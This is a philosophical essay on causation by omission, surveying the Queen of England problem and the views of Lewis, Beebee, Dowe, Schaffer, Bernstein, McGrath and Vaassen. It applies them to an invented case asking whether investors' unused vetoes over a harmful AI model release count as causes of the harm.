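# Causation by omission and which investors' inaction counts as a cause of AI harm

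## Why a simple test of causation makes bystanders causes

Causation by omission is causation by something that a person does not do. A gardener who doesn't water a plant seems to cause its death, and a doctor who withholds a drug seems to cause the patient's death. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether omissions are literally causes and, if they are, whose omissions are among the causes of a harm. This question matters for investors in frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. These investors hold shares, board seats, contracts and sometimes veto rights, which they could use to stop or delay a dangerous decision. If an investor lets the decision go through and people are harmed, the investor's inaction is a cause of the harm on the most familiar test of causation, but so is the inaction of a great many people who have no connection with the lab.

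### Omission, dependence and norm

An omission occurs when an agent does not do something they could have done. An absence is the non-occurrence of any event, whether or not an agent is involved. A drought, for example, is an absence of rain but not an omission. Authors draw the line in different places. Bernstein's survey of the field, *The Metaphysics of Omissions*, applies "omission" to anything that does not occur. McGrath's usage in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory* (2002) is nearly as broad. On her usage, Barry omits to water a plant whenever he does not water it during the relevant period. Neither usage implies fault. In ordinary English, "omission" often suggests that the person ought to have acted, so anyone who starts from that meaning has already taken a side in the dispute.

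An effect counterfactually depends on a cause if it would not have occurred without the cause. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on it in 1973. As Baltimore (2011) explains in *Lewis' Modal Realism and Absence Causation*, the theory holds that one event causally depends on another, distinct event if it counterfactually depends on it, and that one event causes another if a chain of causal dependences links them. To decide what would have happened without an event, Lewis considered the possible situations that lack the event but otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual one, which he called the closest possible worlds. He applied the same test to absences, although he did not think absences were events.

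A norm is any standard by which something is normal or abnormal. *Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) distinguishes statistical norms, which rest on frequency, from prescriptive norms, which concern what people ought to do. For example, a temperature of 32°C is statistically normal for Phoenix in May, and the rule that nobody should interrupt a speaker is a prescriptive norm. Contracts, statutes and functions also set norms. McGrath's examples of functional norms include that an alarm clock should ring at the set time and that a heart should pump blood. The but-for test does not use norms.

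### Four questions about one omission

When harm follows an omission, people may ask four different questions: whether the omission caused the harm, whether the omission was wrong, whether the agent is to blame, and whether the agent is liable, meaning that the law makes the agent pay or suffer a penalty.

An omission can be a cause without being wrong. In McGrath's example, a hit man's not shooting Mr. Big is a cause of Mr. Big's later boarding a plane. A decision not to act can also look wrong even though it made no difference to the outcome. An example is someone who sees a child drowning and decides to stay on the beach, unaware that sharks would have blocked any rescue.

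A person can be blameless for an outcome even when acting would have prevented it. Bernstein's *Omissions as Possibilities* describes a case in which Billy thinks of pouring salt into Suzy's drink as a mean joke but decides against it. He does not know that Suzy will die in five minutes unless she gets a jolt of electrolytes. The salt would have saved her, but Billy is not to blame for her death. Liability follows its own rules. A court may order a careful company to pay for what an employee did, while in many legal systems a passer-by is not liable for ignoring a drowning child.

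In *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, Sartorio takes it as plain that causing something does not make a person morally responsible for it, since people cause countless things they could not foresee. She also defends the more contentious thesis that a person can be responsible for something without causing it. She admits that this is counterintuitive, and Baltimore finds signs that Lewis, too, tied responsibility for an evil to being a causal source of it. If responsibility does require causation, then causation is a necessary condition for blame. A condition that everyone on earth meets cannot help decide whom to blame, so even a reader who cares only about blame has a reason to ask which omissions are causes.

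### The gardener and the Queen

Suppose a gardener promises to water your plant while you are out of town, but doesn't, and the plant dies. His failure seems to be a cause of the death, and it passes the but-for test, because the plant would have lived if he had watered it. But as Bernstein points out in *Two Problems for Proportionality about Omissions*, the Queen of England did not water the plant either, and it would also have lived if she had. So if passing the test is enough to make the gardener's omission a cause, the Queen's omission is also a cause of the plant's death.

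Peter Menzies named this the problem of profligate causes in 2004. In his example, which Baltimore quotes, a gardener has the job of watering the plant, and everyone else in the world takes the place of the Queen. Menzies thought the problem extended beyond omissions. A smoker would not have developed lung cancer without lungs, or without having been born, and it seems absurd to call his birth a cause of the cancer. Omissions make the problem worse because there are so many more of them. Other writers call it the problem of profligate omissions or the Queen of England problem.

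Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. If a harm counterfactually depends on something, that thing is a cause of the harm.
2. Some omissions are causes, the gardener's among them.
3. The plant's death depends on the Queen's omission, and on countless other people's, in the same way as it depends on the gardener's.
4. So the Queen's omission and all those others are causes of the death.

Weslake restricts Premise 1 in two ways. First, the cause and the effect must be fully distinct. Writing the word "plant" depends on writing its first letter, but the letter is part of the word and does not cause it. Second, the dependence must be of the ordinary, "non-backtracking" kind. When we ask what would have happened if the gardener had watered the plant, we keep the past as it was and change only the watering. We do not suppose that he must have been more conscientious all his life and then work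 out what else he would have done differently. Premise 1 makes dependence sufficient for causation but does not require it. This leaves room for causes without dependence, as when two gunmen hit the same victim at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him.

Premise 2 answers the objection that the test applies only to events and omissions are not events. Bernstein supports the premise with two cases in which a weapon goes off and kills civilians, one because an agent presses a lever at a certain time and the other because the agent does *not* press it at that time. An observer would use the omission to predict or explain the explosion just as he would use the act, and the agent is equally responsible for the deaths in both cases. Anyone who denies that the omission is a cause must account for its role in the explanation.

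Bernstein reduces premise 3 to a sentence with two blanks, "If ___'s failure to ___ had not occurred, the outcome would not have occurred." When the second blank is filled with "water the plant", the sentence is true whether the first is filled with the gardener, Barack Obama or an artificially intelligent robot.

McGrath has a version of the argument that does not use premise 1, so giving up that premise is not enough to avoid the conclusion. Barry has promised Alice to water her plant and does not. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, does not water it either. If Barry's omission is a cause and Carlos's is not, some difference between the two men must affect what causes what. The candidates are that Barry made a promise and that he was the obvious person to water the plant, and it is hard to see how either could have that effect. So it seems that both omissions are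 causes or neither is. This version does not appear to rely on Lewis's theory of causation or any other, which makes it harder to reject.

Anyone who denies that George Bush's failure to water Sam's plant caused its death needs a reason, because the death depends on his failure. Henne and colleagues observe that this problem remains even if we accept that a harm can have several causes. If Mary and Cary both promise to water the plant and both fail, both failures may well be causes. They also separate the problem from an older one, the selection problem, which is why people pick out Mary's failure as a cause and pass over Sam's trip, even though nobody would have needed to ask Mary if Sam had stayed home. A good account of salience might solve the selection problem, but the profligacy argument can only be answered with a reason to deny that Bush's failure is a cause at all.

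### The same argument at an AI lab

An invented case gives the problem a corporate form. A lab is about to release an AI model that will do serious harm once it is out. Under the lab's rules the release goes ahead unless the holder of a veto objects within ten days. Several other parties let the ten days pass:

- a fund that appoints two of the lab's seven directors;
- a cloud supplier that runs the lab's computing and owns non-voting shares, which carry an economic interest but no general right to vote on company matters;
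- a shareholder with 0.1% of the votes;
- a regulator able to order a halt;
- 3,000 outsiders with no tie to the lab, each rich enough to pay it to wait.

Nobody acts, and the harm follows. We assume that the lab would have accepted money from any of the outsiders to wait, and that the wait would have given it enough time to find and repair the fault. A payment would then have prevented the harm rather than just delayed it.

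The dependences fit into one line:

H = R(1 − I₁)(1 − I₂)…(1 − Iₙ)

Each variable is either 0 or 1. H is 1 if the harm occurs. R is 1 if the lab starts the release. Each I is 1 if a particular intervention takes place, and the list includes only interventions that would each have stopped the harm on their own. Philosophers and computer scientists call this a structural equation. It gives one variable in terms of others, and one finds out what would have happened by changing a value on the right side and recalculating the left.

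In the actual case, R is 1 and every I is 0, so each bracket equals 1 and H equals 1. I₁ is the veto holder's objection. If I₁ alone changes to 1, the first bracket becomes 0, so the product is 0 and there is no harm. The harm therefore depends on the veto holder's silence. I₂₀₀₀ is a payment by one of the outsiders, a retired shipowner who has never dealt with the lab. If I₁ stays at 0 and I₂₀₀₀ changes to 1, H is again 0. Swapping the two terms leaves the equation unchanged, so it cannot be used to distinguish the veto holder from the shipowner. Setting R to 0 also removes the harm, so the lab is still a cause, but so is everyone whose inaction appears in the equation.

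Each omission at the lab was necessary for the harm but not enough for it, because any one of the others could still have prevented it. With the two gunmen, by contrast, either bullet was enough for the death, so neither was necessary.

The veto holder, the regulator and the 3,000 outsiders each get a term, for a total of 3,002. The fund's two directors get no terms for their votes because they cannot outvote the other five, and the same is true of the holder of 0.1% of the votes. Whether votes that count only in combination can be causes is a harder question. The cloud supplier gets a term only if the lab could not have moved to other computers in time, since refusing service would then have stopped the release. In that case it is included because of its machines, not its shares. Oddly, the test excludes two part-owners of the lab, at least as voters, but includes 3,000 strangers.

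### How far "could have stopped it" narrows the class

An omission is, by definition, a failure to do something that the agent *could* have done, which rules out many of the strangers. Bernstein compares three bystanders who watch a man stop breathing. One knows the Heimlich manoeuvre and does nothing, another does not know it, and a third knows it but is physically incapacitated. Only the first is responsible for the death. Bernstein also reports Sartorio's principle that an omission cannot cause an outcome that would have occurred anyway. By that principle, the would-be rescuer on the beach with the sharks is not a cause of the drowning. An outsider whose money the lab was certain to refuse would be in the same position.

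In the lab example, counting only people who were able to act excludes almost everyone, since few people could raise the sum. All 3,000 outsiders remain, because the example assumes they are wealthy.

Knowledge of the release does not seem to separate the veto holder from the outsiders either. Most of the outsiders may never have heard of the release, but the veto holder, who left the lab's notice unopened for ten days, may not have heard of it either, and few people would say that this stops the veto holder from being a cause. Ignorance seems to bear on blame more than on causation, as it did for Billy and the salt. And if the lab had announced its plans and its worrying test results to the press, so that all 3,000 knew, a knowledge requirement would exclude none of them. *Agency without Action* (Bonicalzi and De Caro, 2024) considers only "witting omissions", more or less clear-eyed decisions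 not to interfere, and still finds an enormous number of bad events that each of us could help to prevent.

Bernstein proposes a more promising limit, based on how much about the world would have to change for the missing act to take place. Suppose a plane crashes after a technician skips a safety check. Very little would have to be different for the technician to have done the check. For Barack Obama to have done it, he would have to know that it needed doing, know how to do it and be at the airport. Abraham Lincoln would have to be alive. On Bernstein's account, an omission matters to an effect if the effect would not have occurred had the missing act been done, and if that act takes place in a possible world close to ours. She calls such omissions "causally salient" but does not call them causes, because she denies that mere possibilities cause anything.

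The test needs some limit of this sort. Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real as ours. Baltimore argues that Lewis would therefore have to hold Santa Claus causally responsible for a lawn that wilted in our world, since the lawn would have survived if Santa had watered it.

Remoteness separates the veto holder from the typical outsider, but only by degree. The veto holder only had to send a message to a lab that was waiting for one. The shipowner would have had to become interested in the lab, decide to spend a fortune, find someone to negotiate with and close the deal within ten days. Bernstein imagines an aviation hobbyist who is near the plane, knows the procedures and faces no barrier to doing the check himself. He is closer than Obama, but she finds no sharp line that settles whether he is close enough. An outsider who funds AI safety work and had already drafted an offer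 to the lab would be in the hobbyist's position.

Closeness also gives the wrong result in some cases. In McGrath's thesis, Larry promises to water plants because he enjoys seeing them die, so the possibility that he waters them is remote. A neighbour, Andrew, came much nearer to saving the plant, because he almost walked past the window and would have broken in if he had seen it drooping. Larry's omission is still a cause of the death. In another version, Alice means to ask Andrew, who is utterly reliable, to water the plant, but she forgets to call him. The nearest possibility in which the plant survives is now one in which Andrew waters it, yet his not watering it does not seem to be a cause, since nobody asked him.

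A veto holder at the lab with a settled policy of never objecting is in a position like Larry's. The firmer the policy, the more remote the possibility of an objection, and the weaker the case for counting the silence as a cause, which cannot be right. Bernstein faces a similar problem with a drug company that habitually skips its trials, and replies that the company earlier failed to correct the habit. This reply is reasonable but limited, because the earlier failure is also an omission, and a company may be as unlikely to correct the habit as to run the trial.

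People sometimes judge two omissions differently even when the missing actions were equally remote. For example, one neighbour has promised to water a plant, and another, who has promised nothing, walks past it every day and sees it wilting. Many people hold only the first responsible. Bernstein accepts that the two waterings are equally close, and attributes any difference in the neighbours' obligations to the promise, which is a norm. She also describes an on-call surgeon who stands idle while a patient dies, and an off-duty surgeon in the same room who checks Facebook while waiting for a ride home. She says both are responsible for the death, because urgency cancels the difference that a contract would otherwise make. If the harm at the lab is grave enough, an informed outsider with the money at hand may be more like the off-duty surgeon than like the Queen of England.

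Three answers to the profligacy argument remain open. Lewis held that all such omissions are causes, and that we leave most of them unmentioned because they are of no interest. Helen Beebee has argued that none of them are causes, though some help to explain what happened. The third answer is that only some are causes, and that something besides dependence distinguishes them from the rest. For McGrath, this is a standard that made the missing act a normal way of preventing the harm.

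## Accounts that do not use norms

Lewis and Beebee (2004) reach opposite conclusions, but they agree that the gardener's omission and the Queen's do not differ causally. Other philosophers have looked for a causal difference that does not depend on what anyone ought to have done.

### Every omission is a cause

Lewis revised his counterfactual theory in *Causation As Influence* (2000). He defended counting so many omissions as causes by arguing that a true statement can still be the wrong thing to say. *Holes, Absence Causation and the Problem of Profligacy* (2025) quotes some of his reasons: the statement might be irrelevant to the conversation, convey a false hint, or be known to everyone already. Suppose someone asks why a plant died and is told that the Queen of England did not water it. For Lewis, this answer is true but misleading, because it suggests that the Queen had something to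 do with the plant.

This view is simple because causation remains a matter of what depends on what, and nobody has to find out who made a promise before saying what killed the plant. Lewis also thought it absurd to deny that absences can be causes, since that would mean denying that the void is deadly, although a person thrown into empty space would die there. He accepted that his theory counts a vast number of absences as causes. As Botterill and Lavelle note in *The Absent Relata Problem*, he was prepared to say that the absence of nerve gas causes our survival at every moment we survive.

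The main objection is that people deny that bystanders' failures are causes, rather than just leaving them unmentioned. When asked whether the Dalai Lama's failure to water a plant caused its death, people typically say that it did not. Beebee grants that some people might change their minds once they notice how similar the neighbours' failures are, but she doubts that they would accept every absence as a cause. The orchids in her example would also have survived if a sprinkler had gone off by accident, or if a cow had got into the house and flicked a glass of water over them with its tail. She admits that her claim about what people would say is empirical, and she offers no data for it.

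A defender of Lewis can reply that people say "no" about the Dalai Lama because "yes" would convey the same false hint as bringing him up unprompted. But if it is no evidence against the theory when people don't mention an omission, or deny that it was a cause, then ordinary judgement can hardly be evidence for the theory, and Lewis relied on ordinary judgement when he insisted that the void is deadly.

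Dowe's *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* (2004) adds a case that is hard to explain in this way. One morning Dowe did not throw a rock through a window across the road, and the window did not break. It would have broken if he had thrown the rock, yet it sounds wrong to say that his not throwing it caused the window to stay whole. Negligence, knowledge and remoteness may explain why people don't count some omissions as causes, but they don't seem to help here, because a man who doesn't throw a rock can know as much as one who does and stand just as near the window.

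On Lewis's view, all 3,002 parties in the lab case are causes, so finding out what caused the harm would not help decide which of them to blame. The veto holder may have had a duty to object, while the retired shipowner had no duty to pay, but on this view the duty affects only blame. The veto holder therefore cannot defend itself by saying that its silence caused nothing, and critics who blame it must show more than that its silence was a cause.

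### No omission is a cause

Beebee thinks of the world's history as a network of events joined by causal relations. If a gardener doesn't water a plant, that omission is not an event, so it isn't part of the network and causes nothing. The events that take place as the plant dries out cause its death.

Her case rests largely on how people decide which absences to call causes. Flora regularly waters her neighbour's orchids as a favour and then stops, and people call her omission a cause because it is unusual. A park ranger doesn't inspect an old tree, which falls and crushes some rare flowers. People call this omission a cause even if it is the ranger's first day, because the ranger had a legal duty to inspect the tree. When England lose a football match, people may say that the striker Michael Owen's failure to reach a cross was a cause of the defeat. They don't say the same about the goalkeeper,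 David Seaman, although England would have won if he had somehow got to the ball.

Beebee thinks a definition based on such standards would describe ordinary speech well, but she rejects it as an account of causation. Two people with different ideas of what a drug company could have foreseen would disagree about whether its failure to warn patients caused their side effects. She finds it wildly implausible that an absolute standard of foresight could settle the disagreement.

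She can still say that the orchids died *because* Flora did not water them. She borrows Lewis's theory of explanation, on which to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, which one can do without naming a cause. For example, "Kennedy died because somebody shot him" gives the information that the history of his death included a shot, without identifying the particular shot. Similarly, the sentence about Flora conveys that the history of the orchids' death included no watering by her, and that they would have lived if she had watered them.

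This moves the problem of profligate causes into explanation but does not solve it. Beebee accepts that the orchids also died because *you* did not water them. That is a poor explanation for a listener who wants to know whom to blame, and she thinks people mistake a poor explanation for a false one. So she too must say that people deny true claims, and she claims only that her view does no worse than its rival here. Botterill and Lavelle also find it mysterious that an absence can causally explain an event without being one of its causes, though they don't consider this fatal.

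Dowe reaches the same conclusion from physics. On his theory, a causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, such as momentum. Two processes interact when their paths cross and they exchange some of that quantity. A thrown rock, for example, transfers momentum to the window it hits. An omission transfers nothing, so Dowe calls causation by omission "quasi-causation". An omission quasi-causes a harm if an actual process caused the harm and the omitted act would have prevented it by interacting with that process.

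At the lab, the relevant process is the release. An objection from the veto holder would have interfered with it, and so would a payment from the shipowner, so both omissions are quasi-causes on Dowe's account. For this reason, Botterill and Lavelle complain that Dowe differs from Lewis only in what he calls such omissions.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore also denies that omissions are causes, in *Causation and Responsibility* (2009). He holds that a person who fails to prevent a harm can be responsible for it because the harm depended on the failure, but that this is a weaker ground for responsibility than causing the harm. Dowe suggests that quasi-causation may track responsibility just as causation does. On Moore's view, the veto holder's silence is, other things being equal, less serious than the lab's decision to release the model. If Dowe's suggestion is right, the silence is not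 less serious merely because it is an omission.

The veto holder may still be to blame on either view, because people can be blameworthy for failing to prevent a harm even if their failure did not cause it. Sartorio's thesis that people can be responsible for things they did not cause allows for this. Someone who holds that responsibility requires causation cannot blame the veto holder in this way, but would also have to excuse the gardener for the death of the plant.

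### How a gun fires

Jonathan Schaffer, who wrote the chapter opposing Dowe's in the same volume, replies with an argument about guns. In a cocked gun, a compressed spring pushes on the hammer, and a catch called the sear holds the hammer back. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way. The spring then drives the hammer forward, the blow ignites the powder, and the burning powder drives out the bullet. The energy that moves the hammer comes from the spring, not from the shooter's finger. The pull of the trigger is linked to the shot only by the absence of the sear.

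So if absences cause nothing, pulling the trigger does not cause the gun to fire, and a murderer who shoots someone does not cause the death. Few causal claims look more secure than the two that this denies. Other ordinary causes also work through absences. A bullet through the heart kills by cutting off the brain's supply of oxygen. Even the shooter's finger bends because a nerve signal leads to the removal of a block that had kept the muscle's filaments from binding to each other.

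Dowe accepts consequences of this kind. He says someone who drowns a woman by holding her head under water only quasi-causes her death, because the act works by keeping oxygen from her. In his view, smoking may also only quasi-cause heart disease. He argues that we often cannot tell causation from quasi-causation and rarely need to, because both serve as means to our ends, as evidence and in explanations. Beebee could answer that the spring moved the hammer and that pulling the trigger explains why nothing stopped it.

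These replies are consistent, but they imply that even a murderer with a gun does not cause the victim's death. An investor therefore gains little by using them to show that its silence did not cause the harm.

Schaffer's argument is also limited because its causal chain starts with an act, the pull of the trigger, before running through an absence. At the lab, nobody removed anything that was holding the release back. The release was going to go ahead when the ten days ran out, and the veto holder didn't stop it. The gun example is a reason to accept some absences as causes, since the hammer moved because the sear was gone, but it doesn't help us choose among the 3,002 parties who could each have stopped the release.

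### Contrasts

Schaffer's own theory, from 2005, treats causation as a relation with four terms, in which *c* rather than *C\** causes *e* rather than *E\**, where *C\** and *E\** are alternatives that did not happen. In an example that Botterill and Lavelle quote, a gardener's napping rather than watering the flowers caused them to wilt rather than blossom. His napping rather than watching the news did not cause this, because they would have wilted either way. The theory needs no negative events, because "the gardener's not watering the flowers" refers to his nap, an ordinary event, and "not" introduces watering as the alternative.

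Botterill and Lavelle point out that if the gardener died before the flowers did, he was not napping or doing anything else that the phrase could refer to. They also think that Schaffer identifies the wrong causal process, because he describes a connection that *would have* run from the watering to the blossoming. Albert Alexander, an Oxfordshire policeman, began to recover after an injection of penicillin in February 1941, but he died in March because there was not enough of the drug for another large dose. To interfere with the process that killed him, someone would have had to stop the bacteria multiplying in his body. That process actually took place, and the recovery after another injection did not. Botterill and Lavelle mention a referee's view that they read too much into Schaffer's words here.

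Weslake tests the theory on a case from Sartorio. The Prince of Wales has promised to water the Queen's plant, but he eats a biscuit instead and gets a stomach ache. If he had not eaten the biscuit, he would have gone for a walk in the cold, which would also have given him a stomach ache. If he had watered the plant, he would not have got one. It sounds wrong to say that his failure to water the plant caused the ache. But on Schaffer's reading, the sentence means that eating a biscuit *rather than watering the plant* caused the ache, which is true. Weslake concludes that we may be able to use contrasts to determine when dependence is enough for causation, but that they don't explain the judgements people make.

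In the lab case, it is difficult to exclude the shipowner because his inaction has a contrast too. Suppose he spent the ten days playing golf. His playing golf rather than paying the lab to wait caused the harm to happen rather than not, just as the veto holder's leaving the notice unopened rather than objecting did. To exclude the shipowner, one has to say that paying was not a relevant alternative, but the four-term relation does not determine which alternatives are relevant.

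Botterill and Lavelle use contrast to limit which absences can explain an event. Suppose a householder uses too much energy because he left an appliance on. Strangers' failure to turn it off doesn't explain this, because the alternative he has in mind is not one in which strangers come in to turn it off. Similarly, someone who asks why the lab's release went ahead may be comparing what happened with a case in which the lab's own rules stopped the release. Only the veto holder's silence explains that difference. Someone who compares it with a case in which a rich benefactor paid to delay the release will get a different answer. The first comparison seems the natural one, but it is hard to explain why without mentioning the role the lab's rules give the veto holder.

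### The right level of detail

Another proposal is that a cause must be proportional to its effect, meaning neither too specific nor too general. Bernstein gives the example of Sophie, a bird trained to peck at blue objects, who pecks at a turquoise one. The cause of her peck is that the object is blue. That it is turquoise is too specific, since she would have pecked at any shade of blue, and that it is coloured is too general.

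Dowe applied this idea to omissions in 2010. "The gardener did not water the plant while humming" is too specific a description of what caused the plant's death, because the plant would have lived if he had watered it without humming. "The gardener did not water the plant" is also too specific, because the plant would have lived if the Queen had watered it. On Dowe's account, the cause is that the plant received no water.

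Applied to the lab's equation, this test excludes the shipowner, but it also excludes the veto holder. Let N stand for (1 − I₁)(1 − I₂)…(1 − Iₙ), so that H = RN. N is 1 if nobody intervenes and 0 if anyone does. Once the lab has started the release, R is 1 and H always equals N, so N has the right level of detail. The veto holder's silence (I₁ = 0) is too specific, because a payment from the shipowner would have prevented the harm even if the veto holder had stayed silent. By this test, the cause of the harm is that nobody stopped the release, which is not the omission of any particular party.

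Bernstein objects that proportionality chooses between descriptions at different levels of detail, while the problem was how to choose between the gardener's failure and Barack Obama's, which have the same level of detail. Proportionality also makes the cause a property of the plant. In her case of the bystander and the man who stops breathing, the cause of death becomes a property of the victim, that nothing pressed on his upper airway, and so on this account nobody else caused his death. Dowe admits that on his proposal the gardener's failure is not a cause. Bernstein calls this result disastrous for theories of moral responsibility.

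She also argues that the test needs a hierarchy of properties, and that negative properties do not form one. Being aqua is a specific way of being blue, and nothing can be both aqua and turquoise in the same place at the same time, but something can easily be neither. Everything that is not blue is also not aqua, but there are endless ways of not being blue, and many of them, such as being the number 17, have nothing to do with colour.

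Weslake moves proportionality from the theory of causation to the theory of explanation. He accepts that eating the biscuit caused the plant to die if the Prince would otherwise have watered it. He thinks we prefer to cite the failure to water because it is a more general explanation, which holds whatever the Prince did instead. By that standard, "the veto holder did not object" is a better explanation than "the veto holder went on holiday", but no better than "the shipowner did not pay".

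### Absences that depend on an object

An account that counts only some absences as causes must distinguish them from the rest without relying on the speaker's interests. Beebee argues that the closeness of possible worlds cannot provide this distinction, because any cut-off would be arbitrary and a cut-off that suits one case might not suit another.

*Holes, Absence Causation and the Problem of Profligacy* offers a different criterion, starting with the heart condition Fallot's tetralogy. A hole between the two sides of the patient's heart lets deoxygenated blood through, so the body gets too little oxygen. Heart tissue is absent from the hole, and so is Gore-Tex, which surgeons use to patch it. Either would have prevented the shortage, yet cardiologists name the missing tissue as the cause, not the missing Gore-Tex.

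The paper's explanation is that a hole depends on the object that it is in, its host. If someone destroys the heart, the hole no longer exists. Filling the hole with heart tissue also destroys it, but a Gore-Tex patch only blocks it. An absence in an existing object therefore counts as a cause if it meets three conditions:

- it satisfies whatever the correct general theory of causation requires;
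- it could not exist without that particular object;
- it is an absence of the kind of material that the object is made of.

The missing Gore-Tex fails the last condition.

A related criterion covers surfaces. If a Gore-Tex patch inflames the heart wall and the inflammation subsides after a surgeon removes it, the absence of Gore-Tex is a cause of the improvement, because the improvement depends on the surface of the heart wall and Gore-Tex was there before. Cow tissue would also have caused inflammation, but its absence is not a cause, because it was never there. The paper also sketches an extension to systems. If someone destroys the magnetic track under a levitating train, the absence of the track is a cause of the train's fall, because the track belonged to the system that held the train up.

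These criteria require some changes to ordinary judgement. If someone removes the cork from a glass bottle and the bottle tips over, we might blame the spill on the missing cork, but the criteria exclude it because the cork and the bottle are made of different materials. The paper accepts this result as better than counting every absence as a cause, or none. It also argues against Tiehen's view, in *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences*, that an omission is a property defined by its causal role. It objects that Tiehen cannot explain why a patched heart still has a hole and a healthy heart does not, since both keep the blood where it should be.

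*Holes, Absence Causation and the Problem of Profligacy* expresses doubt about human omissions. It takes no position on whether Flora, unlike the Dalai Lama, forms a system with her plants, because the nature of social systems is too unclear. It also notes that its criteria distinguish absences of different kinds, such as those of tissue and Gore-Tex, but that Flora's and the Dalai Lama's failures to water the plants are of the same kind.

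An unused veto partly avoids that last difficulty. Anyone can water a plant, but only the veto holder can object under the lab's rules, so a missing objection is a different kind of absence from a missing payment. But the criterion for holes does not apply, because a release procedure is not a material object. If we extend the criterion for surfaces to release procedures, a missing objection counts as an absence only if there was an objection before. A holder who had blocked an earlier release would then be a cause of the harm, but one who had never used the veto would not, which is hard to justify.

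The extension to systems is more promising. The lab's procedure includes a step at which the veto holder can object, but none at which the shipowner can pay. If the procedure is the system, the veto holder's silence is a cause and the shipowner's is not, whether or not the veto holder had a duty to object. But it is unclear where the system ends. The paper suggests that a lack of money in a bank account might count as a cause within the banking system, and in a system that wide the shipowner's missing payment might count too. If the system is only the lab's procedure, a contract or company rule sets its boundary, and contracts and rules are norms. A defender could reply that the rule only gives the veto holder a power to object, without specifying when to use it. That would keep duties out of causation, but not norms.

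## Norm-based accounts of omission causation

McGrath explicitly includes norms in her definition of causation. On her view, the gardener's omission is a cause of the plant's death and the Queen's is not, because the gardener was supposed to water the plant. She developed this view in her 2002 dissertation and published it in 2005. Other philosophers have since given norms a different role in causation, and their accounts sometimes differ from hers on who counts as a cause.

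### Normal ways of preventing a harm

"Supposed to" cannot mean "morally ought to" here, because an alarm clock has no moral duties, yet if Kathy's clock doesn't ring, its failure to ring is a cause of her arriving late. McGrath also rejects a test based on what it was reasonable to expect. Suppose that Larry, who makes his promises in bad faith, plants false evidence that an innocent woman, Iris, will water the plant. Anyone who sees this evidence should expect Iris to water the plant and Larry not to, but Larry's omission is a cause of the plant's death and Iris's is not. Reasonable expectations depend on the evidence available at a given time, and McGrath thinks that facts about causation by omission do not.

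Her own test relies on the broader idea of what is normal. An act is a "would-be preventer" of an effect if it would have prevented the effect had it taken place. The plant's death has countless would-be preventers, including a watering by Barry, who promised to do it, and one by Carlos in Australia. An omission causes an effect if and only if:

1. the omission occurs;
2. the effect occurs;
3. the missing act is a *normal* would-be preventer of the effect.

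The third condition is met if, in the closest possible situations where something prevents the effect, it is normal, by some actual standard, for this kind of act to prevent it. The person who failed to act need not have been the one most likely to act. A neighbour who nearly noticed Larry's plant drooping might have come closest to saving it, but Larry watering it would still have been a normal way for it to be saved, because he had promised to.

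The standards can come from almost anywhere:

- **Promises and morality:** people are supposed to keep their promises.
- **Design:** an alarm clock is supposed to ring at the set time.
- **Biology:** tadpoles are supposed to become frogs, although most get eaten first.
- **Care and maintenance:** houseplants are supposed to get water, and bicycle tyres air.
- **Natural laws and regularities:** water is supposed to flow downhill, and rain to come in April.
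- **Personal habit:** Alan hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant, so his watering it is normal.
- **Local practice:** at a fishmonger's called Frank's Fish, lobsters are supposed to be in the tank.

Standards can conflict. By the standards of biology, Frank's lobsters belong at the bottom of the ocean. McGrath requires only that one standard make the missing act normal. Larry's habits make it normal for him to let the plant die, but the practice of promising makes it normal for him to water it, so his failure to water it is a cause of its death. A habit can also be the standard that makes the missing act normal. If Larry usually lies about his age but doesn't on his birthday, he meets the ordinary standard for answering questions but departs from his own habit. His not lying can therefore be a cause of Harry's putting a forty-first candle on the cake.

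Barry's omission may have further effects that nobody asked him to prevent, such as the death of a bug that fed on the plant. To cover these, McGrath adds that an omission also causes an effect if the missing act is a normal would-be preventer of an earlier event that causes that effect. Suppose the harm in the lab case bankrupts an insurer. If the veto holder's silence is a cause of the harm, it is also a cause of the bankruptcy, even if nobody gave the veto holder the job of protecting insurers.

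McGrath's test relies on the idea of prevention, which is already causal, so she does not claim to define causation in non-causal terms. She applies the test only where the effect counterfactually depends on the omission, and uses it to determine which of those omissions are causes.

### Normal omissions that still seem to be causes

The normal proposal is easy to confuse with the simpler view that an omission is a cause only if the omission itself is abnormal. Vaassen (2022), in *Absence and Abnormality*, calls this view the categorical claim and notes that several philosophers have treated it as a consequence or summary of McGrath's proposal. The two views agree that a gardener's failure to water his plants can be a cause of their death, and that Jeff Bezos's failure to water a stranger's plants cannot. The gardener's neglect is abnormal, and watering the plants is a normal way for him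 to keep them alive. Neither is true in Bezos's case.

Vaassen separates the two views with a variation on Schaffer's argument about guns. In a single-action revolver, the shooter cocks the hammer by hand, and pulling the trigger only moves the sear, the catch that holds the hammer back. The sear's not blocking the hammer seems to be a cause of the shot. If it weren't, the causal chain from the trigger to the shot would have a gap.

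But this absence is not abnormal. Guns are usually uncocked, and in an uncocked gun the sear does not block the hammer. A sear is also supposed to release the hammer when someone pulls the trigger. One might object that we should ignore the trigger pull when judging whether its effect was normal. Vaassen replies that we often have to consider what caused an effect to judge whether a device functioned properly. A barometer that gives a high reading is working properly if high pressure produced the reading, but not if the needle was stuck. Moral rules and customs do not apply to a sear. So the categorical claim wrongly implies that the sear's not blocking the hammer is not a cause of the shot.

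The normal proposal gives the right answer. In the closest situations where something prevents the shot in a normal way, the shooter has cocked the gun but not pulled the trigger, and the sear holds the hammer back. The sear's blocking the hammer is therefore a normal preventer of the shot.

In a double-action revolver, one pull of the trigger both cocks the hammer and releases it. The sear could prevent the shot only by failing to release the hammer, which would be a malfunction. If nobody pulls the trigger, the hammer is not cocked and the sear has nothing to hold back. So the sear does not normally prevent the shot by blocking the hammer, and the normal proposal implies that the absence of blocking is not a cause of the shot. This seems as wrong as it did for the other gun. The categorical claim fails too, because the release is as normal here as it was there.

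Vaassen considers the reply that a jammed sear is still the *most* normal way to prevent the shot. He sees no reason why it should be more normal for the sear to malfunction than for any other part. Even if the sear were the most reliable part of the gun, and every other part had a 50% chance of failing, we would still say that the release of the hammer caused the shot. One could also treat any departure from a stationary state as abnormal. This might reconcile the categorical claim with the first revolver, but Vaassen thinks the second would still be a counterexample.

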